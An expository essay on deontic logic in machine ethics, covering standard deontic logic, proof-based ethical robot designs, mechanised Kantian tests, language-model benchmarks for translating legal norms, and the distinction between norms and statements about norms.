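# Deontic logics in machine ethics and what they assume about morality

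## Deontic logic and its use in machine ethics

Deontic logic studies what follows from claims about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Philosophers developed it from the 1950s on, mostly without machines in mind. Since about 2005, researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines behave towards people and other machines, have put it to practical use. A designer writes an ethical code as a set of formulas, and a program derives from them what a robot must, may or must not do.

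The results depend on the logic as well as the code. A logic of obligation has axioms, and an axiom about obligation can be a claim about ethics, as happens even in the simplest system.

### Three operators from one

Let O(p) mean "it is obligatory that p", P(p) "it is permitted that p" and F(p) "it is forbidden that p", where p is any sentence describing a state of affairs, such as "the robot delivers the medicine". Logicians usually take O as basic and define the other two from it, using ¬ for "not":

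- P(p) = ¬O(¬p). Something is permitted if there is no obligation to the contrary.
- F(p) = O(¬p). Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

The pattern follows the logic of necessity, in which "possibly p" means "not necessarily not p". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers had noticed the parallel by the tenth century, and versions of these definitions appear in Ockham and Leibniz. A logician need not begin with O. In *Deontic Logic*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1956) began with permission. He called an act forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. If both the act and its omission are permitted, as with smoking in a smoking compartment, the act is morally indifferent.

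The traditional scheme also places everything in exactly one of three classes: obligatory, forbidden or optional. The definitions guarantee that everything falls into at least one class, but they allow O(p) and O(¬p) to both hold, which would make p both obligatory and forbidden. The threefold division therefore assumes that obligations never conflict.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) turns that assumption into an axiom. Modal logicians know the system as KD, after its two characteristic axioms, and Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, call it "unusually simple and elegant". On top of ordinary propositional logic it has the following parts, with → for "if … then":

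- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory too, then so is its "then" part.
- Axiom D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Modus ponens: from p and p → q, infer q.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then O(p) is a theorem.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, which are sentences provable without premises, such as "the robot delivers the medicine or it does not". It does not allow anyone to infer "the robot ought to have delivered the medicine" from "the robot delivered the medicine". It is still odd to call a trivial theorem obligatory, and few logicians defend the rule on its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of modal logics.

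This convenience has a drawback, because necessitation and axiom K together give a four-line proof of the inheritance rule: if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q).

1. Suppose that p → q is a theorem.
2. Then O(p → q) is a theorem, by necessitation.
3. O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)) is an instance of axiom K.
4. So O(p) → O(q) is a theorem, by modus ponens from lines 2 and 3.

The inheritance rule has some welcome results. If a robot ought to deliver the medicine and record the delivery, it ought to deliver the medicine. But the rule also implies that if the robot ought to deliver the medicine, it ought to deliver it or destroy it, a less welcome result known as Ross's paradox. The proof does not use axiom D, so a logician who gives up D to allow conflicting obligations must still deal with the inheritance rule.

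### Ideal worlds

The axioms determine which formulas one can prove, and a semantics defines when a formula is true. The usual semantics for SDL uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A model consists of a set of worlds, a list of the basic sentences true at each, and a relation that picks out, for every world, the worlds that are ideal relative to it. O(p) is true at a world when p holds in all the worlds ideal relative to it, P(p) when p holds in at least one of them, and F(p) when p holds in none. The relation must be serial, which means that for every world, at least one world is ideal relative to it.

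For example, let m be "the robot delivers the medicine" and s be "the robot plays music" in a model with four worlds. The same two worlds are ideal from the standpoint of all four.

| World | m (medicine) | s (music) | Ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | yes |
| w2 | true | false | yes |
| w3 | false | true | no |
| w4 | false | false | no |

Suppose that w4, where the robot stands idle and silent, is the actual world. O(m) is true there because m holds in both ideal worlds, w1 and w2. O(s) is false because s fails in w2, and O(¬s) is false because ¬s fails in w1, so playing music is optional. The sentence "m or s" holds in both w1 and w2, so the robot also ought to deliver the medicine or play music, as follows from the inheritance rule.

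Axiom D holds in the model because of seriality. For O(m) and O(¬m) both to be true at w4, m and ¬m would both have to hold in w1, which is impossible. Without seriality, there could be no world that is ideal from w4. Every p would then vacuously hold in all ideal worlds, so O(m) and O(¬m) would both be true. In this semantics, the claim that obligations never conflict is therefore equivalent to the claim that each world has at least one world that is ideal from it.

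The model also shows why deontic logicians reject the formula O(p) → p. The corresponding formula for necessity holds, since whatever is necessarily true is true. But at w4 the robot ought to deliver the medicine and does not, so O(m) is true and m is false. A logic with O(p) → p as a theorem could not describe a broken obligation. The idea that whatever happens is permitted also fails at w4, because the robot does not deliver the medicine there and not delivering it is forbidden. Von Wright made the general point that nothing follows from the performance of an act about whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

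None of this explains why w1 and w2 are the ideal worlds. Someone who thought background music was an insult to patients would mark only w2 as ideal, and every theorem of SDL would still hold.

### From von Wright to the first ethical robots

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally made the first attempt at a symbolic deontic logic in 1926. It went wrong because his axioms implied that whatever is obligatory is true and whatever is true is obligatory. The field as it now exists began with von Wright's paper "Deontic Logic", which McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* dates to 1951. The 1956 text reprints it.

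Von Wright's system differs from SDL in ways that matter for machines. Its operators apply to types of act, such as theft or smoking, while SDL's apply to sentences. It also lacks necessitation, because von Wright could find no logical argument that a trivially unavoidable act must be obligatory, and he left the matter open. It does include axiom D as a "Principle of Permission", under which, for any act, either the act or its omission is permitted. Von Wright defended this principle by appealing to ordinary language, in which people seem unwilling to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden.

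Over the next decade or so, logicians fitted the system to the general theory of modal logic. Hilpinen and McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, place the "standard" systems and their formal semantics in the 1960s. In the process, logicians dropped the reference to an agent. In standard deontic logic (SDL), O(m) means that it ought to be the case that the medicine arrives, but it doesn't specify who ought to bring this about.

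Researchers in machine ethics took up deontic logic in 2005. According to Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, a symposium held that autumn by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) "kick-started" the field within computer science. Its contents list (AAAI, 2005) includes "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic", alongside papers on utilitarian robots and Asimov's laws. At the same meeting, Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, discussed a Kantian approach in which a machine could test the maxim of a prospective action for consistency and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory, the same three categories that deontic logic uses. Also in 2005, *Privacy deontic epistemic action logic and software agents*, by Wiegel, van den Hoven and Lokhorst, combined deontic logic with logics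 of knowledge and action.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) made the fullest early case for choosing logic over other ways of building AI. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* proposes that robots perform only actions that a program can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. They argued that logic suits ethics because ethicists already state their theories as explicit sentences and reason over them. They also pointed to the long success of logic in computer science. Their strongest argument was that proofs justify more trust than tests. A robot can pass every test and still fail on the next run, whereas a proof guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. Because people can also read proofs, they preferred natural deduction, a style of proof close to the way mathematicians argue, to the more mechanical methods that many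 theorem provers use, and they expected the software to explain its proofs in plain English.

The argument from trust is good, but it depends heavily on the premises being true. A proof that an action is permissible relies on the code, a description of the situation and the axioms of the logic, and a mistake in any of them can make the conclusion false. The argument from the habits of ethicists is weaker, because the fact that moral philosophers argue in sentences does not show that O, with the axioms of SDL, captures what they mean by "ought". There is still no agreement on which deontic logic is best, so Benzmüller and colleagues built software that lets users swap one logic for another and compare the results.

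The small community working on such systems meets, among other places, at the workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots. The third edition took place at the University of Manchester on 3 November 2026, after a day of tutorials. Its topics include logics for morality, the representation of ethical theories, and the specification and verification of ethical behaviour (FEAR, 2026). The organisers named in PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026) come from Manchester, Bergen, Bath, Sheffield and Warwick. Louise Dennis of Manchester, the programme chair, recalled about five people at the first workshop, and Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*, found a much more mixed crowd at the latest tutorial. A theologian opened the day, the economist Marcus Pivato spoke on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and Radu Calinescu of York presented a method for turning people's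 expectations of autonomous systems into precise rules that engineers can check. Several of the same researchers helped organise a workshop at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026 that covered both formal methods and ethics that emerges among interacting AI systems.

### Implicit commitments

Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that they had no preference among ethical theories. The overseers could choose a utilitarian, Kantian or divine-command ethical code, and the technology would work with any of them. Whether a logic can be that neutral depends on what its axioms presuppose.

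In this report, an implicit commitment is an assumption about ethics, stated or not, that must hold for a formalism's inferences to be correct on its intended reading. The reading determines what the axioms are about. If O(p) means only "the hospital's rulebook requires p", the axioms of SDL are claims about a rulebook, and a careful drafter may be able to make them true. If O(p) means that p is morally required, they are claims about morality, and drafting cannot make them true.

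Such commitments come in three kinds. Logical commitments concern which inferences are valid. For example, anyone who uses SDL accepts that a duty to deliver the medicine implies a duty to deliver it or destroy it. Normative commitments concern which acts are right. A designer who marks only the silent world as ideal, for instance, forbids the music. Metaethical commitments concern what sort of thing an ought-claim is.

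Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that they are something else, such as attitudes, plans or prescriptions, so that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing or tells people not to steal. The semantics of SDL assigns O(p) a truth value at every world. This suits cognitivists, but non-cognitivists who use SDL must explain what the truth value stands for. Von Wright's early paper treats deontic sentences as expressing true or false propositions, perhaps relative to a moral code. He later changed his position. His last works, as quoted in Žarnić's *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities*, describe deontic logic as the study of conditions "which must be satisfied in rational norm-giving activity", and so as a discipline for people who issue norms.

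Axiom D, which Bringsjord and colleagues call "intuitively self-evident", takes a side in a moral dispute. When someone has made two promises in good faith and can keep only one, some moral philosophers say that this person is obliged to keep each of them and will do wrong either way. Under axiom D that description is a contradiction, so at most one of the promises can still bind, and breaking the other violates no obligation. Von Wright noticed something similar in his 1951 system, which makes it logically impossible to be obliged to choose between forbidden alternatives. A footnote there cites Aquinas, who held that nobody can be in such a position except through an earlier wrong act of their own. Von Wright also admitted that, for some laws of the system, intuition does not settle whether logic or a particular moral code makes them true.

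## From a written ethical code to a proved action

A robot that acts only on proof needs premises to prove things from. In the method of Bringsjord and colleagues, the route from a written code to an action runs as follows:

1. People choose an ethical code and write it in English. The code can mix theories, for example a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.
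2. They translate the code into formulas of a deontic logic.
3. They add facts with no ethical content. Some are general, such as the fact that "later than" is transitive. Others describe the workplace, such as the floor plan of the hospital.
4. A theorem prover searches for a proof, from the code and the facts together, that a proposed action is permissible.
5. If the prover finds one, the robot may act. If the software cannot reach a verdict, the robot waits while its human overseers work out the answer with an interactive reasoning system.

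In the slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) explained the need for human help by calling machines "such dim reasoners". Machines have since become far better at finding proofs. But the first three stages come before any proof, and a prover cannot check whether people did them well.

### Two robots in a hospital

The worked example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then fourteen years away. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but recovering. Robot R2 looks after patient H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and the drug that controls the pain is very expensive. The robots could do two harmful things:

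- **term**: R1 ends H1's life support without authorisation, so that five people on waiting lists can have the organs.
- **delay**: R2 holds back H2's pain medication to save money for a hospital that is short of it.

Since SDL leaves out agents, the example uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty in which obligations belong to them. Let O(R1, p) mean "R1 ought to see to it that p" and Does(R1, p) mean "R1 sees to it that p". The overseers have four candidate codes. (The original names for K and K⋆ are O and O⋆, which would clash with the operator O.)

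| Code | Formulas | Content |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → O(R1, term) | R1 ought to end H1's life support |
| J⋆ | J⋆ → J; J⋆ → O(R2, delay) | As J, and R2 ought to delay the drug |
| K | K → O(R2, ¬delay) | R2 ought to give the drug on time |
| K⋆ | K⋆ → K; K⋆ → O(R1, ¬term) | As K, and R1 ought to keep H1 on life support |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, and K is closer to common sense. Bringsjord and colleagues then ranked the four possible outcomes using symbols instead of numbers, to avoid suggesting that the ranking measures utility.

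| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the drug on time | +!! (best) |
| keeps life support on | delays the drug | − |
| ends life support | gives the drug on time | −! |
| ends life support | delays the drug | −!! (worst) |

The last premise is that the robots fulfil their "stringent" obligations, written O(R, O(R, p)) → Does(R, p). If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it sees to it that p. The doubled obligation marks a duty as more severe than an ordinary one, such as being on time for a meeting.

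The overseers can now ask, for each code, whether the prover can derive +!! from it. The answers are no for J, J⋆ and K, and yes for K⋆. To derive +!!, the prover needs both Does(R1, ¬term) and Does(R2, ¬delay), and K⋆ supplies them:

1. K⋆ implies K, and K implies O(R2, ¬delay).
2. K⋆ also implies O(R1, ¬term).
3. If both obligations are stringent, each robot does what it ought to do.
4. The ranking assigns +!! to that pair of acts.

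Line 3 takes extra work because the codes state single obligations and the assumption covers only doubled ones. Bringsjord and colleagues left it to human overseers to prove, using an interactive system, that the obligations are stringent.

J fails because it obliges R1 to end H1's life support, and J⋆ leads to the worst outcome. K contains no bad rule and gives R2 the right duty, but it has no rule for R1. The best outcome is therefore possible under K, but nobody can prove that it will happen, and a method that requires proof can reject a code for such a gap just as it can for a bad rule.

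Stage 4 is meant to produce a proof that a particular act is permissible, but the queries in the example test which code guarantees the top-ranked outcome. The designers drew up that ranking themselves, and no code implies it. An overseer who ranked the lives of five organ recipients above H1's could run the same queries with the same software and reject K⋆.

### What the authors could not solve

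Bringsjord and colleagues named three problems with their approach. The first is that it does not tell robots what to do after somebody has broken a duty. The method aims at robots that take only permissible actions and perform all their obligatory ones, but even if the robots never fail, the people who work with them will. SDL also turns some consistent stories about a broken duty into contradictions, as a puzzle by Roderick Chisholm shows.

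The second problem was speed, because proofs tend to take longer in more expressive logics, and real codes need expressive logics. The hospital example doesn't need quantifiers ("for all", "there is"), but even Asimov's first law, that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, does. Bringsjord and colleagues write it as a formula about every robot, every human and every state of affairs that would injure the human. They estimated that a code and its supporting facts would contain at most four million formulas, and argued that provers could already handle sets of that size.

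Finally, the method does not work where nobody can state a code. They recommended that engineers not deploy robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English. This may be the hardest of the three, because faster provers and better logics would not help. Even a code that people can state in English may be hard to translate into formulas.

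### One prover for many logics

General-purpose theorem provers have no operator for "ought", so users have to encode it. Bringsjord and colleagues encoded the rules of proof, treating each deontic formula as an object and using a predicate T to state that the object is a theorem. The second formula for K⋆ then becomes K⋆ → T(o(r1, n(term))). Here "o" and "n" are ordinary function symbols for "ought" and "not", so any standard prover can read the formula.

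Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, encode the meaning of the operators instead. Their framework, LogiKEy, uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as over individual things. It runs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant: a person writes definitions and conjectures, and the software checks every step of a proof. In LogiKEy a deontic sentence becomes a property that some possible worlds have and others lack. "O(p) is true at world w" becomes

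∀v (R(w, v) → p(v)),

where R(w, v) means that v is ideal relative to w. No deontic symbol remains, so the prover can treat the sentence like any other piece of mathematics. The software hides this translation, and users type O(p) as usual.

Axiom K and the necessitation rule follow from this definition alone. To obtain SDL, the user adds one postulate, that R is serial, which makes axiom D a theorem. The assumption that obligations never conflict is therefore a single line in a file, and a user who rejects it can delete that line.

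By 2019 the library included SDL and its close relatives and two logics of conditional obligation, one by Lennart Åqvist and one by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. There were also first experiments with input/output logic, which works from an explicit list of "if a, then b" rules instead of a set of worlds. One tool in Isabelle passes a conjecture to a range of automatic provers, and another, Nitpick, searches for a counterexample. A designer can therefore check whether a code contradicts itself before any robot uses it. A known theoretical drawback of higher-order logic is that no program can settle every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that many deontic formulas translate into fragments where a program always can, and that the drawback often caused no problems in their case studies.

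LogiKEy has three layers, with logics at the bottom, ethical or legal theories in the middle, and applications at the top. Its case studies include European data protection law and the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle. In a finished system, a planner would propose actions and an ethical reasoner would check each critical one before the machine carried it out. The planner could be a neural network, since the reasoner checks the proposed action and not the computation behind it.

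When an application produces a strange verdict, the designer may revise the theory or the underlying logic. This is sensible engineering, but revising the logic is hard to reconcile with the idea that its axioms are self-evident, because a designer who replaces an axiom after it leads to the wrong answer about a patient is treating it as a moral claim that cases can refute.

### Mechanising Kant's test

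Kant's Formula of Universal Law seems to remove the need for a long written code. Under it, people may act only on maxims that they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is a personal principle of action, such as "when I need money, I will promise to repay a loan and then not repay it". The formula contains no list of forbidden acts, so in principle a machine could use it to test any maxim.

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) distinguished three ways such a test might work. It could deduce verdicts directly from facts by checking for consistency. It could use commonsense reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Or it could resemble belief revision, in which a reasoner adjusts a whole body of beliefs to fit a new one. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers had already warned that a bare consistency test may be vacuous, because it would forbid only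 maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The false-promise maxim, for example, leads to a contradiction only when combined with the fact that people stop believing promises that everyone breaks. Later versions of the test all have to include facts of this kind.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, start from the idea that people act for reasons. An action plan has the form C ⇒ A, where C lists the conditions that the agent a regards as sufficient reason for the act A. The plan passes the test only if

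◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that the reasons could still hold, and the act could still happen, if everyone with those reasons did the same.

Suppose a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If every such shopper stole, the shop would lock its watches under glass and install a security system, and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails. An ambulance driver who turns on the siren to reach a meeting with his boss seems to have a plan that passes, because few drivers are ever late for such a meeting in heavy traffic, and the city might never notice. Hooker and Kim rule this out by requiring the plan to be as general as the driver's real reasons. If he would also use the siren when late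 to collect his children, his reason is that he is late for something important, and a plan based on that reason fails.

They conclude that their method needs human judgement only on matters of fact. This seems too optimistic. The verdict depends on what the driver would do on another day, and even if that is a fact, nobody can look it up.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds the universal law test as an axiom to the Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's logic, in about 100 lines of code. A maxim has three parts: circumstances, an act and a goal. The axiom follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of the test and prohibits a maxim if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone adopted the maxim. Singh limited the axiom to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances do not already include the act or the goal, after finding that the unrestricted version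 leads to contradictions.

The main demonstration contrasts lies with jokes, which both involve saying something false. Singh assumes that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. Universal lying would therefore defeat the liar's goal, which requires someone to believe the falsehood, but the joker's goal doesn't depend on being believed. Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

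Yet the printed proof about lying cites neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption about belief, seemingly because of a misplaced "not". The printed definition counts a maxim as well formed if, in every world, ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A), where C stands for the circumstances, G for the goal and A for the agent's act. But ¬(C → G) is true only where C is true and G is false. This means that in every world, a well-formed maxim's circumstances hold, but the agent does not perform the act or reach the goal. The supposition that everyone adopts the maxim is then false in every world, so the maxim fails the universal law test whatever it is about. The intended condition was surely that C fails to imply G in at least one world, which requires putting the "not" before "every".

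This also weakens Singh's other evidence. The system passed all eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, while an adaptation of Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two and the plain logic passed none. But three of the tests check whether the system can prohibit acts of a certain kind, which is easy for a system that prohibits too much. Another requires that obligations never contradict each other, so a system that allowed real moral conflicts would fail it. Singh also used Isabelle to prove that one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Korsgaard's argument for this verdict relies on assumptions about what the murderer believes. According to a comment in Singh's proof, these assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof does not use them.

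In Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, the proof does use its facts. Karli considers making a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. The background facts are that somebody else also wants travel money, that a promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The proof then goes like this:

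1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise. Since somebody else wants it, she wills a world that contains a false promise.
2. In that world nobody believes promises to repay, so they do not bring in money. Karli therefore wills that her own promise will not work.
3. She also wills her maxim, and so wills that her promise will work.
4. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

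The third background fact is far too strong, because it implies that one false promise destroys all trust. Olson accepts that the practice of promising survives occasional breaches and hopes to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

Two of Olson's rules about the will closely resemble principles of SDL. The first, that nobody wills both p and ¬p, parallels axiom D. The second, that whoever wills p also wills whatever p implies, parallels the inheritance rule. Under the second rule, a surgeon who wills an operation that will leave a scar also wills the scar, though many moral philosophers would object that the surgeon only foresees it.

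Someone must also describe the maxim before any of these tests can start. Singh notes that a maxim of lying for easy money can pass the test if its circumstances include being called John Doe, since few people have that name. In Olson's example, a murderer truthfully describes the act as destroying a collection of cells, and the test may permit it. Olson grants that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, which the test was meant to replace.

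### The two meanings of "if"

A misplaced "not" is one way for a translation to go wrong. The word "if" causes more trouble, because an English rule often does not settle how to translate it. Take a rule for the medicine robot: "If the robot delivers the medicine, it ought to record the delivery." With m for the delivery and r for the record, there are two obvious candidates:

- O(m → r): it ought to be that, if the robot delivers, it records.
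- m → O(r): if the robot delivers, it ought to be that it records.

Neither formula implies the other. Suppose the doctor has cancelled the dose, so that in every ideal world the robot neither delivers nor records anything. The robot delivers the dose anyway. O(m → r) is true, because m is false in every ideal world, which makes m → r true there. But m → O(r) is false, because m is actually true and r is false in the ideal worlds.

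Now suppose that the robot delivers nothing and the hospital does not require records, so some ideal worlds contain unrecorded deliveries. Then O(m → r) is false, but m → O(r) is true only because m is false. The second formula is true whenever the robot makes no delivery, whatever the code requires, so it is a poor way to state a standing rule.

The two formulas also lead a robot to different conclusions:

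| Situation | From O(m → r) | From m → O(r) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot ought to deliver but has not done so | It ought to record | Nothing follows |
| The robot has delivered, with no duty to do so | Nothing follows | It ought to record |

The first row uses axiom K (deontic detachment), and the second uses modus ponens (factual detachment). Both formulas can cause problems. With O(m → r), a robot that treats every derived obligation as a task to carry out might record a delivery while the medicine is still in the cupboard. With m → O(r), it avoids that mistake, but only because the rule gives it no guidance until after the delivery. Some logicians reject both translations and use a two-place operator, O(r|m), for conditional obligation.

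Translating the formulas back into English can also introduce errors. Bringsjord and colleagues' English version of code J⋆ tells R1 to delay the drug, although the formula assigns that duty to R2. The slip is harmless in a short example, but in a code of thousands of formulas, overseers who read only the English would approve rules that differ from the ones the robot follows.

### Language models as translators

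Translation by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers have tried using language models. The first task is to recognise which sentences state obligations. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words such as "must" or "ought to" to everyday sentences that state no obligation. GPT-4o labelled 2% of the sentences as deontic without these words and 98% with them. For the largest Llama 3.1 model in the test, the figure rose from 1% to 86%. The added words also changed people's judgements, but less sharply.

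The question may cause part of the effect, since a grammarian would call "you must take an umbrella" deontic even if it states no real duty. But the bias persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was an obligation, or whether it mandated compliance in all cases. A translator with this bias would turn friendly advice in a staff handbook into binding rules. Combining worked examples with explicit reasoning reduced the bias.

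*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole route from rules to answers. It has 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each task supplies the rules, the facts of a case and a question, such as how much tax someone owes. In one setting, the model answers directly. In the others, it writes a program in Prolog, a language of facts and if-then rules, and a solver runs the program to get the answer. Only some of these prompts include worked examples.

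The table shows the best scores among eight general-purpose models on the hardest tasks. Scores for tax sums and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores out of 100, averaged so that both possible answers count equally.

| Hard tasks | Best score with Prolog | Best direct score |
|---|---|---|
| Tax sums (35) | 44.4 (o3) | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Baggage fees (80) | 90.8 (o3) | 37.8 (o3) |
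| Tax claims, true or false (30) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Immigration appeals (28) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law, yes or no (78) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Prolog helped greatly with baggage fees, but only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, o3's score fell from 90.8 to 18.5. On tax claims and immigration appeals, the best direct answers beat the best programs. The test sets are small and the margins of error often exceed 15 points either way, so small differences in the table mean little. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, so their scores don't show what the best current models can do.

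The way the programs failed is likely to stay relevant for longer. Many ran normally but gave the wrong answer. Dou and colleagues sorted the errors on cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the largest group, between 42% and 52%, came from applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as a mistaken filing status. The solver worked correctly in such cases, as a theorem prover would if given a bad formula.

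The benchmark's reference programs deserve some caution for the same reason. Models wrote them, and the main criterion for keeping one was that it ran and gave the correct final answer. A program with the wrong rule can easily meet that criterion on a yes-or-no question. The benchmark also does not test the choice between O(m → r) and m → O(r), because Prolog has no built-in operator for obligation and the questions ask for sums of money or one of two verdicts.

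Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on baggage fees from 15.9% to 60.4% when it was given worked examples, but the model stayed below 10% on tax sums.

A follow-up paper, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), drops the translation step. The model receives the statute as a file, searches it with command-line tools, can use Python for arithmetic, and then answers directly. With the stronger of the two main tool set-ups, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%. Four of the six open-weight models did worse than before. Dou and colleagues conclude that tools amplify the ability a model already has and do little for weak models.

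Their own results complicate the contrast between proprietary and open models, since the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B got the highest score of all, 77%. Some of the failures were also due to slowness, as about a quarter of the open models' runs in that set-up exceeded the ten-minute limit and were counted as wrong. Scores from the two benchmark papers are not directly comparable, since GPT-5.1 scored 16% on direct tax sums in the first and 54% in the second.

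By the standards of the 2006 method, better answers of this kind would be only a partial improvement. An overseer can read the model's searches and final answer, but has no formal version of the statute to inspect and no proof that the answer follows from it.

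## Norms and statements about norms

Suppose a hospital's rulebook is translated into formulas for a robot's knowledge base, and one of them is O(m), where m is "the robot delivers the medicine". The translator has to decide whether O(m) is an order to the robot or a statement that the rulebook requires the delivery, because the two readings need different logics. Both have the same formula in SDL and the same sentence in English, "the robot ought to deliver the medicine".

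### Giving permission and reporting it

Von Wright explained the difference in *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). His example is the sentence "You may park your car in front of my house." A homeowner who says this to a visitor may be giving permission. The words then create a norm, and it makes no sense to call them true or false. The homeowner may instead be answering a question about the local parking regulations. The sentence is then true or false depending on whether the regulations allow parking there. Von Wright called the content of such a report a norm-proposition. He credited the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius with first noting the ambiguity clearly, in 1941.

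A norm-proposition is true because a norm exists. If a visitor asks why parking is allowed, a homeowner can point to the council's regulation. Why the council adopted it is a separate question about its aims. If a robot's formulas are reports of norms, the robot can cite a rule but can't explain the reason for having it.

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that norms and norm-propositions have different logical properties and that logicians should study them separately. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, rebuilds their system with possible worlds. It keeps O and P for the norms and adds an operator N, "it follows from what the authority has laid down that". Three kinds of report are then easy to write:

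- N(O(p)): the code requires p.
- N(P(p)): the code expressly permits p, or implies a permission. This is strong permission.
- ¬N(O(¬p)): the code does not forbid p. This is weak permission.

Since P(p) is short for ¬O(¬p), strong permission is N(¬O(¬p)), which means that the code contains a ruling that p is not forbidden. Weak permission, ¬N(O(¬p)), differs only in the position of the first "not" and means that the code lacks a ruling that p is forbidden.

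### A code with a gap and a contradiction

Suppose the hospital's code has three rules:

1. If a dose is due, the robot must deliver it.
2. During quiet hours, the robot must not make deliveries.
3. The robot may use the staff lift.

Quiet hours have begun and a dose is due. The table shows what the rules, each taken on its own, imply about three acts.

| Act | Required | Forbidden | Weakly permitted | Strongly permitted |
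|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the dose | yes (rule 1) | yes (rule 2) | no | no |
| Using the staff lift | no | no | yes | yes (rule 3) |
| Playing music | no | no | yes | no |

On the reporting reading, the first row is a counterexample to axiom D, O(m) → ¬O(¬m). "The code requires the delivery" and "the code forbids the delivery" are both true, and together they form a consistent report of a contradictory code. Alchourrón, whom Åqvist quotes, called such a code "a regrettable situation, but not an impossible one" and added that lawyers know how common it is.

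The last row shows that an act can be not forbidden without anyone having permitted it. No rule forbids or permits music, because whoever wrote the code never thought about it. The definition P(p) = ¬O(¬p) works for reports of weak permission, but it fails if P is supposed to report that someone has given permission.

Alchourrón also counted every required act as strongly permitted. That would change the last entry in the first row to "yes" and make the delivery both forbidden and strongly permitted. Von Wright's definition excludes this combination. In *The Analysis of Norms*, another chapter of the same book, he calls an act strongly permitted only if it is subject to a norm and no norm forbids it.

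A designer can therefore use SDL for reports about some codes but not others. Axiom D holds if the code never contradicts itself. If the code also has no gaps, weak and strong permission coincide. Someone has to check each code for contradictions and gaps.

Åqvist's logic tolerates the contradiction only in a limited sense. The two reports N(O(m)) and N(O(¬m)) can both be true, but the axioms allow them to be combined, so the code also requires m ∧ ¬m. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the code then requires everything, and the gap in the last row of the table disappears. To keep the table as it stands, a designer needs a logic that tolerates conflict better.

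### Closing the gaps

In earlier work, von Wright had counted whatever a code does not forbid as permitted, but he came to think this was a serious error. Nobody can list every possible act in advance, because new skills and institutions bring new kinds of act, and a lawgiver who has never considered an act has not permitted it. The same problem arises whenever a software update gives a robot a new ability.

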